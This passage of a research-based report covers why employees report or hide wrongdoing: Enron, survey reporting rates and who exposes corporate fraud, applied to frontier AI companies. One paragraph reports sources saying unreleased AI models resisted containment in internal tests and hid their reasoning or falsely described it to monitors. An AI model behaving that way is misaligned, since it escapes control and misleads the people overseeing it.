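# Why Employees Report or Stay Silent About Wrongdoing, and What It Implies for AI Companies

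## Reporting, silence and the steps between a problem and the public

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by a current or former member of an organization to someone who may be able to act on it. Employees can often see fraud or danger long before outsiders do. Since the 1980s, researchers in organizational behavior, accounting, finance and safety science have studied why some employees report it and others stay silent. Sherron Watkins, a vice president of the American energy company Enron, faced that choice in the summer of 2001.

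Watkins, an accountant by training, began working that June for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and reviewed assets that the company might sell. Enron had hedged several of them, meaning another party had agreed to cover the loss if their value fell. That party was a group of entities called Raptor, which she understood to belong to a partnership that Fastow ran. Enron's own stock backed Raptor's promise. By August Raptor owed Enron more than $700 million and, as far as she could tell, had no other business from which to pay, so Enron's shareholders would bear the loss. Under the accounting rules as Watkins knew them, a company may never use its own stock to avoid a loss on its income statement.

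Watkins asked colleagues for an explanation, but none of their answers reassured her. She did not go to Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, because she believed it would be a "job terminating move", as she testified to a US House subcommittee in February 2002. Skilling suddenly resigned on 14 August 2001. She sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, the same day, and eight days later she met him for a little over half an hour, bringing five memos. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, which was the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time, according to CNN Money's *Watkins* (2002).

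Researchers have measured how often people who see what Watkins saw report it, why they do, what happens to them afterwards, and how often a corporate fraud comes to light because of them. Whether the numbers also hold for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a newer and harder question, because staff there may see signs of a danger that no court or regulator has yet dealt with.

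### What counts as whistleblowing

Wrongdoing is illegal, immoral or dangerous conduct that an organization's leaders control. A witness is an employee who has seen wrongdoing or danger, or has good evidence of it. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by former or current members of an organization, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employers' control, to people or organizations that may be able to do something about them. Later researchers have used this definition most often.

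The least obvious word in Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing is "illegitimate", which they took from the sociologist Max Weber. In this sense, an organization has the authority to do something only as long as its members and society accept that doing it is the organization's business. Some firms once made employees buy the firm's products, a practice that lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. A lawful but dangerous practice can also be illegitimate if the people who know about it do not accept that the company has any right to take the risk.

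The definition covers people who have already left the organization, people who stay anonymous, and people such as internal auditors whose job requires them to report what they find. It excludes customers and other outsiders who never belonged to the organization. It also excludes anyone with the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels an unsafe product does not count. Suggestions do not count either, and an employee who argues against a legitimate decision that he or she dislikes is engaging in a different kind of dissent. A report counts whether the employee is motivated by resentment or loyalty.

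Hersh (2023) points out in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* that whistleblowing has no universally agreed definition. Most definitions cover more than illegal acts, but they differ on whether the whistleblower must belong to the organization, whether motive matters, and whether the disclosure must go outside the organization.

The last of these disagreements, over whether internal reports count as whistleblowing, has the most effect on the evidence. Internal reporting means telling a manager, a hotline, the compliance office or the board. External reporting means telling a regulator, a legislator, a journalist, an outside evaluator or the public. Some scholars before 1985 counted only external reports as whistleblowing. Others also counted internal complaints that went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli chose the wider definition. They argued that a report to anyone shows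 that somebody knows about the conduct and means to stop it, which may threaten the people in charge, and that nobody had yet studied whether internal and external reporting differ in practice. Under the narrower definition, Watkins was not a whistleblower, because she took her warning to Lay and a company lawyer. The definition also affects how many people are counted as reporting wrongdoing, since a survey that includes telling a manager will find more of them than one that asks only about calls to a regulator.

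On 5 October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing that AI companies "are being extremely reckless given the stakes". The Jamaica Observer called him a whistleblower in the headline of *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), but he is a borderline case under Near and Miceli's 1985 definition. He qualifies as a former member, and the conduct he described is under his old employers' control. Recklessness need not break any law, so the conduct would have to count as "immoral" or "illegitimate". The definition's wording leaves it debatable whether a city council can do anything about frontier AI, and whether a general judgment of recklessness, as opposed to a particular fact, amounts to a disclosure.

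Voice is a broader term that means raising a concern or suggestion with people who could act on it, whether or not there is any wrongdoing. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the idea in 1970, when he contrasted voice, an attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs, with exit, an escape from it. *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) describes how academic fields have since used the word differently. Industrial relations scholars study unions, works councils and grievance procedures, assume that workers and managers want different things, and see exit as the alternative to voice. Organizational behavior scholars study individuals who speak up informally, assume that interests mostly align, and see silence as the alternative. They usually treat whistleblowing as a separate topic, so their findings about employees who offer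 ideas for improvement may not apply well to employees who have found a fraud.

In this literature, silence means withholding a concern one has, so an employee who never noticed the problem is not silent. Silence that is widespread among an organization's employees is called organizational silence. An employee who resigns and keeps the reason private has chosen both exit and silence.

### The steps a warning must pass

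Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the conduct is wrongful and then whether to report it. The organization decides whether to stop the conduct and then whether to punish the reporter. If we divide the observer's part further and end with the response, there are six steps between a problem and any action on it. Watkins's testimony touches on all six, but it is one participant's account. Skilling, who had appeared before the same subcommittee a week earlier, denied knowing that the hedges had failed to move the risk off Enron.

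1. Someone notices. A company that divides its work among many teams may leave most of them with no view of the problem. Knowledge of Raptor was common in Enron's finance staff and in the units that had used it, while the pipeline and trading groups, Watkins said, had no idea.

2. The person reads it as a problem. Colleagues who treat a practice as normal can talk a witness out of a correct suspicion. People explained Raptor to Watkins "with no concern in their voice", and a company lawyer asked how she could possibly be right when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and its law firm, Vinson & Elkins, had approved the structure. Cliff Baxter, an executive who had complained to Skilling about deals with Fastow's partnerships, told her later that he would have pushed further had he known that anything was illegal.

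3. The person feels responsible. Where many people know, each can suppose that somebody better placed will deal with it. Watkins herself felt compelled to write to Lay only when Skilling left.

4. The person judges the cost, and whether a report would do any good. Fear of losing the job can stop a witness here, and so can the belief that nothing will change. Watkins had both reasons for avoiding Skilling: she wanted another job in hand first, and she thought the attempt "fruitless". She had also heard that Fastow had berated a colleague who complained about Raptor, after which people would not discuss it even at the water cooler.

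5. The person chooses a channel. A witness may know of no channel, or only of ones that lead back to the people responsible. Watkins's own superior was Fastow, so the ordinary route was useless to her. She used a call for questions ahead of a staff meeting.

6. Someone listens. The recipient may lack the power, the understanding or the will to act. Lay promised to look into the matter, but the review went to Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on many of the deals, with the instruction not to second-guess the accounting. The accounting was the whole of her complaint. The firm reported that the accounting had been appropriate and that only the "cosmetics" were bad.

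Near and Miceli add that the cycle can start again. A witness whose internal report fails may report outside the organization, and one who suffers retaliation, meaning harm done because they reported, may then report the retaliation. Watkins went back to Lay in late October to urge him to correct the accounts. Her memos became public only because congressional investigators found them and released them on 14 January 2002, five months after the anonymous letter and weeks after the bankruptcy.

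Most warnings can fail even if no single step is very hard to get through. If four out of five warnings got through each of the six steps, only about one in four would get through them all (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

### Why AI companies raise the question

Enron's published accounts for 2000 carried a footnote on the Fastow partnerships, which Watkins thought wholly inadequate but which at least gave outside analysts something to examine. Outsiders usually have much less information about an AI model that a company has not released. They cannot test the model, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the information shared about a developer's practices is what the developer has chosen or had to disclose.

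Staff therefore hold much of the evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to the people monitoring them. Such observations are danger signals, meaning evidence inside an AI company that a system could cause serious harm.

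Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model for security reasons. Readers can do little to check the claims of either the sources or the companies. Because the sources chose to talk to a journalist, their number doesn't indicate how many of their colleagues agree with them.

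Fraud and unsafe AI releases also differ in law. Fraud is a crime, and an accountant who finds it knows roughly what to call it. Releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be clearly risky without breaking any law, as Bommasani and colleagues note. This leaves the witness less sure at the second step that there is anything to report. It also leaves them more exposed at the fourth, because many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees claimed that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, they are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

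### Base rates

Nobody can yet look up how often employees of frontier AI companies report danger signals. A common way to estimate an unknown rate is to start with a base rate (how often the thing happens across a whole class of cases) and adjust it for what is special about the new case.

Suppose a survey finds 1,000 employees at many companies who have witnessed wrongdoing. Of these, 450 told someone inside the company and 50 told someone outside. The reporting rate, the share of witnesses who report, is 45 percent for internal reports and 5 percent for external ones. Suppose also that 20 people at another company know of a serious problem there. With no other information, the best first guess is that nine of them will report it internally and one will report it externally.

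That is an average, so it does not guarantee that anyone will report outside the company. If each of the 20 decided independently, with a 5 percent chance each, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent (1 minus 0.95 to the 20th power). But colleagues do not decide independently, because they work for the same managers, have often signed the same contracts, and watch what the others do. If a shared fear keeps all 20 quiet, the true chance could be far lower than 64 percent.

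A reporting rate from one group may mislead about another, because hospital nurses, bank clerks and AI researchers differ in what they see and what they stand to lose. The rate may also measure something other than what the reader wants to know. If employees brought to light 20 of 100 frauds that became public, that 20 percent is their share of exposed frauds, not the chance that a witness will report. It also leaves out the frauds that stayed hidden, perhaps because every witness kept silent. A reporting rate is therefore of little use until one knows what the researchers counted as a report and how they found the witnesses.

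## How reporting is measured, and how many witnesses report

Across surveys, the share of witnesses who report ranges from under 1 percent to 86 percent, depending on how the question describes wrongdoing and what counts as a report.

Most figures on reporting come from large surveys that ask employees what wrongdoing they saw and what they did about it. Researchers also ask people about hypothetical cases, stage wrongdoing in a laboratory, and study the records of company hotlines and government enforcers.

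### Surveys of witnesses

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US association of compliance professionals, has surveyed employees since 1994. Its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, recruited through online panels between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65 percent had observed at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year, and 72 percent of those who had said they reported it. According to a trade-press article by Jaeger, the 72 percent includes reports made inside or outside the organization, so telling one's own manager counts the same as calling a regulator.

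The wording of the question greatly affects how many employees say they observed misconduct and how many of those say they reported it. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) used one general question about misconduct and found that, in the median country, 33 percent of employees had observed some in 2020 and 81 percent of those had reported it. When ECI switched to a list of specific kinds of misconduct, its figures for 2020 became 60 percent and 68 percent. A list probably reminds people of incidents they had forgotten or thought minor, which are the ones they are least likely to have reported.

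The answer options also affect the measured rate. ECI's reporting rate for the United States rose from 69 percent in 2017 to 86 percent in 2020, and ECI says a change in the options may account for the difference. In 2017 respondents could answer yes or no. In 2020 they could say that they had reported every behavior they observed, some of it, or none, and ECI counted both "every" and "some" as reporting. An employee who saw five kinds of misconduct and reported one therefore counts as a reporter. The rates for individual kinds of misconduct are a better guide to the chance that a witness will report any particular thing. For the common kinds, the US rates in 2020 ranged from 40 percent for favoritism to 60 percent for abusive behavior.

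Other surveys find far fewer witnesses than ECI does. The Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute surveyed more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and 25 percent had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity at work in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). The accounting firm EY measured unreported concerns instead. In its *Global Integrity Report* (2024), 19 percent of employees and 43 percent of board members had concerns about misconduct in the last two years that they chose not to report. These are shares of everyone surveyed, so calculating a reporting rate would also require knowing how many people had concerns.

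Ethisphere, a company that assesses and benchmarks other companies' ethics programs, finds less reporting than ECI. Its *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025) draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, and half of the employees who had witnessed misconduct said they did not report it. The companies are not a random sample, and firms that pay attention to their ethics programs probably do better than average, which makes the figure more worrying. However, commercial firms in this field have a reason to show that companies need help.

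The Australian project Whistling While They Work is the largest academic study. Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, reports on its second phase, in which 17,778 people in 46 public and private organizations in Australia and New Zealand answered a questionnaire. Of the 7,326 who had observed wrongdoing, 5,055 (69 percent) had raised a concern about the most serious case they saw. Brown gives rates of 74 percent for the public sector and 69 percent for the private sector, but the rates calculated from the study's table of respondents are 71 and 66 percent. Brown thinks the sample is probably unrepresentative, because most of the organizations already had a strong interest in whistleblowing, and cites earlier work suggesting that around half of witnesses typically report.

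About a third of the concerns that Brown's reporters raised were purely workplace or personal grievances, such as bullying or unfair promotion. A bullied employee has a personal reason to speak up, which an employee who notices false accounts may lack. The rate for wrongdoing that harms outsiders could therefore be higher or lower than 69 percent.

US federal employees have answered similar questions for decades. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that hears federal workers' appeals and studies the civil service. About 42,000 people responded, a response rate of 58 percent. MSPB asked whether, in the past 12 months, they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activities involving their agency. Only 11.1 percent said yes, far below ECI's figures, partly because the question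 leaves out rumor and most ordinary bad behavior. Of these witnesses, 35.0 percent said they had not reported the activity. MSPB's later survey, in 2021, covered harassment, engagement and prohibited personnel practices, but the main topics listed in its methodology report, MSPB (2025), do not include what witnesses of wrongdoing did.

Reporting by federal employees has changed little over time. MSPB (1984) compared surveys from 1980 and 1983 and found that fewer employees claimed to know of illegal or wasteful activity, but that employees were not measurably more willing to report it. Between 1992 and 2010, the share who had seen wrongdoing fell again, from 17.7 to 11.1 percent. The share of witnesses who did not report fell from 39.8 to 35.0 percent, but the share who told their immediate supervisor also fell slightly. MSPB concluded that employees were hardly more willing than before to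 do something that could lead to change. ECI's US reporting rate rose from 56 to 86 percent between 2000 and 2020, and the much smaller change in the federal figures is a reason to suspect that part of that rise comes from the way ECI asks about reporting.

All of these surveys rely on what people say about themselves. A respondent may remember a vague remark to a manager as a report, and nobody checks. MSPB warned in its newsletter about its 2021 survey results on prohibited personnel practices that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened" (quoted in Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021*, 2023). The surveys also miss anyone who did not notice the problem or did not think it wrong, so their rates describe only what happens after a person recognizes wrongdoing.

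### Whom the witnesses told

MSPB's 2010 survey shows best how the rate depends on who receives the report, because it asked witnesses to tick everyone they had told.

| Whom witnesses told (US federal staff, 2010) | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Co-worker | 35.9% |
| Immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| Family member or friend | 20.5% |
| Higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
| Higher-level agency official | 8.6% |
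| Union representative | 7.2% |
| The agency's Inspector General | 5.1% |
| Congress (member or staff) | 1.8% |
| Law enforcement official | 1.5% |
| Office of Special Counsel | 1.1% |
| Government Accountability Office | 0.6% |
| News media | 0.6% |
| Advocacy group outside the government | 0.6% |
| Other | 8.8% |
| Did not report the activity | 35.0% |

MSPB treats the 35.0 percent as the people who told nobody, which would mean that 65 percent reported. But some of those people told only a friend or a co-worker. If a report has to reach a supervisor or a senior agency official, the rate is at least 33.4 percent, the share who told their immediate supervisor, and at most 61.9 percent, the sum of the three management rows. The sum is only an upper limit because many witnesses told more than one person.

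External reporting is much rarer. The shares of witnesses who reported to Congress, law enforcement, the Office of Special Counsel (which takes federal whistleblowers' disclosures), the Government Accountability Office, the media and advocacy groups add up to 6.2 percent. The true share is lower if any witness used more than one of these channels. Inspectors General are harder to classify, because they belong to the agency but investigate it independently. Including them raises the upper limit to 11.3 percent. Fewer than one witness in a hundred went to the press, or around 30 people in this sample.

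The Australian study found a similar pattern. A. J. Brown, who led it, said in a statement from Griffith University (2019) that organizations get the first chance to deal with a problem at least 97 percent of the time. About 16 percent of whistleblowers ever go to an external official body, and about 1 percent go there directly. Fewer than 1 percent go to the media, and only after trying internal or regulatory channels. If 69 percent of witnesses report and 16 percent of those go to a regulator or integrity agency, about 11 percent of all witnesses report outside their organization, and fewer than 1 percent do so without first telling their employer.

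A fair starting estimate is that around half of witnesses tell someone inside the organization with the power to act, perhaps more in organizations that take an interest in the subject, and that between one in twenty and one in ten tell an outside authority. The surveys provide less evidence about how people respond to serious physical danger than about how they respond to wasted money. Only 4.6 percent of MSPB's witnesses, roughly 200 people, said the worst thing they had seen was the toleration of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The largest group, 38.9 percent, had seen waste in a badly managed program.

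### What people say they would do

Surveys of real witnesses are slow and expensive, and the researcher cannot control what the witnesses saw, so many studies use vignettes instead. Participants read a short story in which, for example, a colleague falsifies an expense claim, and rate how likely they would be to report it. The researcher can change one detail, such as the size of the theft, and see whether the answers change.

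The weakness of this method is that respondents risk nothing by answering, and some answers make them look better than others. When MSPB asked all its respondents in 2010 what would be important to a decision to report, 97 percent chose danger to people's lives and 16 percent chose being eligible for a cash award. Neither number is a reliable measure of what motivates people in practice.

In Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85 percent of employees say they would report misconduct if they witnessed it, but fewer than half of those who do witness it report it. EY cites an earlier Ethisphere report with figures of 93 and 50 percent. The second figure in each pair covers only employees who have seen misconduct, and they may work in places where reporting is more dangerous or less useful. Part of the gap could therefore come from their circumstances, and only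 part from people overestimating their willingness to report.

A laboratory experiment can separate these two explanations. *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes one with 149 students at a university in Amsterdam. An experimenter told each student about a planned study of sensory deprivation. He said that participants in an earlier version had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had refused to let some of them stop. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement to recruit others, leaving out the harm. A committee was supposedly still deciding whether to approve the study, and the next room had the committee's forms and a mailbox, so the student could object without the experimenter knowing. Each student could comply, refuse, or report the study to the committee.

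The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students from the same university and asked what they would do.

| | Predicted for oneself | Actually did |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused, but did not report | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Almost two-thirds of the students who made predictions expected to report, but fewer than one in ten students in the other group did. Both groups came from the same population and considered the same situation, so a difference in workplaces cannot explain the gap. The students who made predictions expected only 37.3 percent of typical students at their university to report.

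The experiment is strong evidence that people misjudge themselves, but 9.4 percent is a poor estimate of the reporting rate in a workplace. The students had a few minutes to decide, no colleague to consult and no evidence beyond what the experimenter told them, all of which would make reporting less likely. They also had no job to lose, which would make it more likely. An employee who learns of a problem over several months differs from the students on all these points.

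*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Some of the studies measured intentions to report and others measured actual reporting. The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions than to actual reporting. So if a vignette study finds that some feature of a workplace makes people much more willing to report, the effect on actual reporting is probably smaller.

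This kind of meta-analysis does not follow the same people from intention to action. The weaker relationship with behavior may also be partly statistical, because a yes-or-no answer about a past event is a cruder measure than a rating on a scale.

### Hotline records

Many companies run a phone or online hotline for reports of misconduct, and its logs record what employees actually submitted. The largest collection of these logs belongs to NAVEX Global, which sells hotline and case-management services. Its *2020 Hotline Benchmark Report* (2020) covers 3,255 customers that received ten or more reports in 2019. An article on JD Supra gives a total of 1.4 million reports and a rate of 1.4 "per employee". That rate must be per 100 employees, because the article later describes 5 or more per 100 as much higher.

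A hotline rate doesn't count the employees who saw misconduct and kept quiet, so a company with few reports may have little misconduct or a frightened staff. Surveys suggest that hotline logs also miss many reports. If 65 percent of employees observe misconduct in a year and 72 percent of those report it, then about 47 in every 100 employees say they have reported something, more than thirty times the NAVEX rate. The two sources cover different companies and years, and some survey respondents may exaggerate, but most of the difference probably comes from conversations that were never logged. Ethisphere finds that employees make 60 percent of their reports to a person, and that the immediate manager is among the four channels they use most.

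NAVEX also leaves out customers with fewer than ten reports. At 1.4 reports per 100 employees, a company of 300 people would receive about four a year. The benchmark therefore excludes small firms and larger ones whose staff rarely use the reporting line.

The hotline itself may also fail. In *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about possible misconduct. At about one in five, he met an obstacle that would hinder a report, such as a disconnected phone line. If such an obstacle stopped an employee from reporting, the company's records would show no report, even though the employee had tried to make one. The test does not measure how many employees would try to report.

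### Cases that leave no file

Enforcement files usually describe real wrongdoing, because investigators have tested the allegations, and they often record what the whistleblower did before going to the authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays awards to people whose tips lead to successful cases. Seven of the eight people who received awards in fiscal year 2019 had also reported their concerns inside the company, according to the law firm Debevoise (2019).

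Most people who report to a regulator can have told their employer first even when almost half of all witnesses tell nobody. Suppose that 1,000 employees witness wrongdoing. Of these, 490 say nothing, 500 tell their manager, and 10 go straight to the regulator. Most of the 500 are satisfied with the answer or give up, but 70 go on to the regulator. The regulator then hears from 80 people, of whom 70, or seven in eight, reported internally first.

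Studying only the SEC's award files would introduce survivor bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that were selected. The files omit witnesses who kept silent and tips that didn't lead to an award. They also omit problems that managers fixed after an internal report, because those employees had little reason to go to the SEC. A researcher could therefore overestimate how often witnesses report wrongdoing and underestimate how often companies fix it when employees report it internally.

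Surveys have a milder form of the same bias, because they usually question people who still have a job. MSPB samples current federal employees. Some respondents in 2010 nevertheless said they had been fired for reporting, which MSPB called odd, since a fired employee would be in the sample only after being reinstated or rehired. If reporters lose or leave their jobs more often than silent witnesses do, a survey of current staff will undercount them.

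Brown's Australian data allow a rough check on whether departures distort the reporting rate, because respondents were also asked about wrongdoing at previous employers. Of the 1,779 people who described a case from an earlier job, 70 percent had reported it, compared with 69 percent of the 5,547 who described one from their current job. The similar rates suggest that departures caused little distortion in this sample, although it could not include anyone who reported wrongdoing and never found another job.

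## Who first uncovers corporate fraud

Survey researchers ask witnesses of wrongdoing what they did. Some finance researchers instead start with frauds that became public and trace how each one came out. In the best-known study of this kind, employees were the first to expose 17 percent of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management or board. No other group exposed more, but most of these frauds came out some other way.

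### Large American companies, 1996 to 2004

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when bad news hits a large company's share price, so a list of them probably misses few important frauds but includes many frivolous suits. According to the October 2009 draft, whose abstract is almost identical to the published one, the researchers first narrowed 2,171 suits to the 501 against large domestic companies. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and several special types, including cases in which someone other than management had started the fraud, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 cases in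 which the company could not have known of the coming trouble when it made its optimistic statements. The remaining 216 are, strictly speaking, only alleged frauds, because all the companies settled before a verdict and almost none admitted wrongdoing.

For each case, Dyck and colleagues searched a news database, which returned about 800 articles, and looked for whoever set the scandal in motion. A law student and at least one of the three researchers coded every case separately, and a year later the researchers recoded every case without looking at the earlier answers. They gave no credit to people who only added details to a story that was already breaking, so they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with detecting the Enron fraud, rather than Sherron Watkins.

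As a check, they looked at share prices around the date they thought each fraud came out, and found an average fall of 20 percent over two days. This is good evidence that they found the right date but weaker evidence that they named the right person, since a share price falls as far whoever supplied the news.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table below shows who revealed the other 152. Its last column weights each case by the settlements and fines that followed, with the largest amounts capped.

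| Who exposed the fraud first | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
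| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, who have the most direct duty to catch false accounts, together exposed 26 cases, the same number as employees. Journalists tended to expose larger cases. The median settlement and fine was $145.5 million where the media exposed the fraud, $36.3 million where an employee did, and $34 million across all 152 cases, according to Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) in *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”*.

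Employees lead short sellers, the next group, by only four cases, and the short sellers' total is partly a guess. Short sellers are investors who profit when a share price falls, and they have good reasons to hide their part in spreading bad news. The researchers therefore credited them with a case whenever short selling in the three months before the news had been far above its level in the previous year. This rule raised their total from 5 to 22, and ten of the 17 extra cases had previously been credited to the company. But heavy short selling may only mean that some investors had their own suspicions. Without the adjustment, employees account for 18.3 percent of 142 cases, and analysts come second with 24.

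The 2007 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales puts the employee share at 19 percent. NBER's summary of that draft (2007) gives a sample of 230 cases, the same number as in the 2009 draft before the last filter, so the 19 percent figure probably includes the 14 cases that the researchers later removed. Decisions about short sellers may also explain some of the difference from the later figure.

### Employees hidden in the other categories

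Employees may have been the source of some cases credited to journalists. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only if the article cited no source, named or anonymous, but they admit that an employee could have secretly tipped off the reporter. In the extreme case that this happened in all 20 media cases, employees would account for 46 of the 152 cases, or 30 percent.

Other whistleblowers may be hidden in the 64 cases in which the company itself revealed the fraud. The researchers found that the vast majority of these cases followed a change of management or a financial crisis, and they credited the whistleblower when one was about to force the company to disclose. But an employee who quietly warned a new chief executive would not appear in the newspapers, nor would one whose warning led managers to stop a fraud before the public heard of it.

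The share of cases revealed by the company itself also depends heavily on the sample. It is about a third in this study, but the appendix reports 49 to 58 percent in samples of companies that corrected their published accounts and 71 percent in one sample of SEC enforcement cases. Those samples contain much smaller companies, which analysts and journalists watch less closely. If the company is the source in 71 percent of cases, all other groups together account for at most 29 percent, so the 17 percent figure for employees would be far too high as a share of all exposed frauds. Even in this study's sample of large companies, the employees' share of all cases is only 12 percent (26 of 216).

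The employees who first uncovered fraud held varied jobs. Eight of the 26 entries in the researchers' list describe accounting or finance staff, such as a corporate controller or a division's chief financial officer. One is the chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, who resigned soon after taking the job and forced the firm to reveal its problems. He probably had the authority to stop the practice himself, so Near and Miceli would not count him as a whistleblower. Another entry describes mechanics at America West Airlines, who made an unusual number of calls to a federal safety hotline while their union was negotiating over the use of outside contractors. The mechanics had something to gain in those negotiations. The aviation regulator put the airline on a watch list, and shareholders then sued because the airline had falsely described the extra inspections as routine. That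 false statement, rather than the safety problem itself, was the fraud.

### Access to information

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how easily different people can find out about fraud. Employees may gain less than short sellers from exposing it, but they often come across evidence in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to reconstruct the fraud from published accounts.

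To test this idea, the researchers listed ten kinds of possible detector for each of the 152 cases and estimated what made each more likely to expose the fraud. Detectors without inside access were about 15 percentage points less likely to do so, after allowing for rewards of money and reputation. When the researchers weighted cases by size, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero. They concluded that the difficulty of gathering information deters outsiders in smaller cases, but that outsiders will gather it anyway when the stakes are high enough.

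The test supports their explanation only moderately. It treats two of the ten groups, employees and auditors, as having inside access, because most of the detectors in those groups had used inside information. In the raw counts, those two groups account for 42 cases, or about 14 percent per group, compared with 9 percent per group for the other eight, a gap of about 5 points. The larger estimate of 15 points therefore depends on how the researchers measured the other incentives.

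Access to information also isn't enough to make someone expose fraud, since auditors had it and exposed only 16 cases. The researchers think that few frauds, if any, can take place without several employees knowing, so if knowledge were enough, employees would have been the first to expose most cases. Money is another influence. The government pays people who report health care fraud against it, and outside that industry employees exposed only 14 percent of cases.

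Each group's share of the frauds exposed also depends on how many the other groups expose. Among frauds that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US corporate accounting law of July 2002, auditors exposed 6 percent and employees 18 percent. Among those that ended afterwards, auditors exposed 24 percent and employees 13 percent. The second period has only 38 cases, five of them exposed by employees, so the employees' decline could easily be chance. Their share could also have fallen because other groups exposed more frauds, without any employee becoming less willing to speak.

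### Frauds that examiners investigate

People who claim that employees are the main detectors of fraud often cite different figures, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). This professional body for investigators surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which an insider defrauded the organization they worked for. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

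A tip was the first sign of the fraud in 43 percent of cases. Internal audit came next with 15 percent and management review with 13 percent. Of the tips, 55 percent came from employees, 21 percent from customers and 11 percent from vendors. Because the 43 percent includes tips from customers and vendors, employees account for only about 24 percent of all cases (0.43 × 0.55). Another 14 percent of tips were anonymous, and if employees sent all of them, their share of cases would be about 30 percent.

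That is still higher than the 17 percent in Dyck and colleagues' study, but ACFE records how the organization first learned of the fraud, while Dyck and colleagues recorded how the public did. An employee who tells the internal auditor about a colleague's theft counts in the ACFE study, but would count in Dyck and colleagues' study only if the public learned of the fraud through that employee.

The two samples also cover different kinds of fraud. Nine in ten of ACFE's cases involve someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and 6 percent involve false financial statements. The median loss is $104,000, while the median settlement and fine in the sample of large companies is $34 million. That sample also excludes cases that management did not start, whereas owners or executives committed only about 16 percent of ACFE's frauds. Most of ACFE's cases are therefore not wrongdoing under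 the leaders' control, and because the employer is usually the victim, the people who receive the tip have good reason to act on it. The 17 percent figure is a better starting point for estimating how often employees expose the people in charge, even though its sample is smaller and older.

Employees are the largest single source in both studies, though only narrowly in the first. They still account for a minority of cases in each.

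### Frauds that nobody detects

Both studies cover only frauds that somebody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later tried to estimate how many frauds go undetected, using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Its clients included about a fifth of all large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the companies' books closely. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' directors were also suspicious of anything Andersen had approved.

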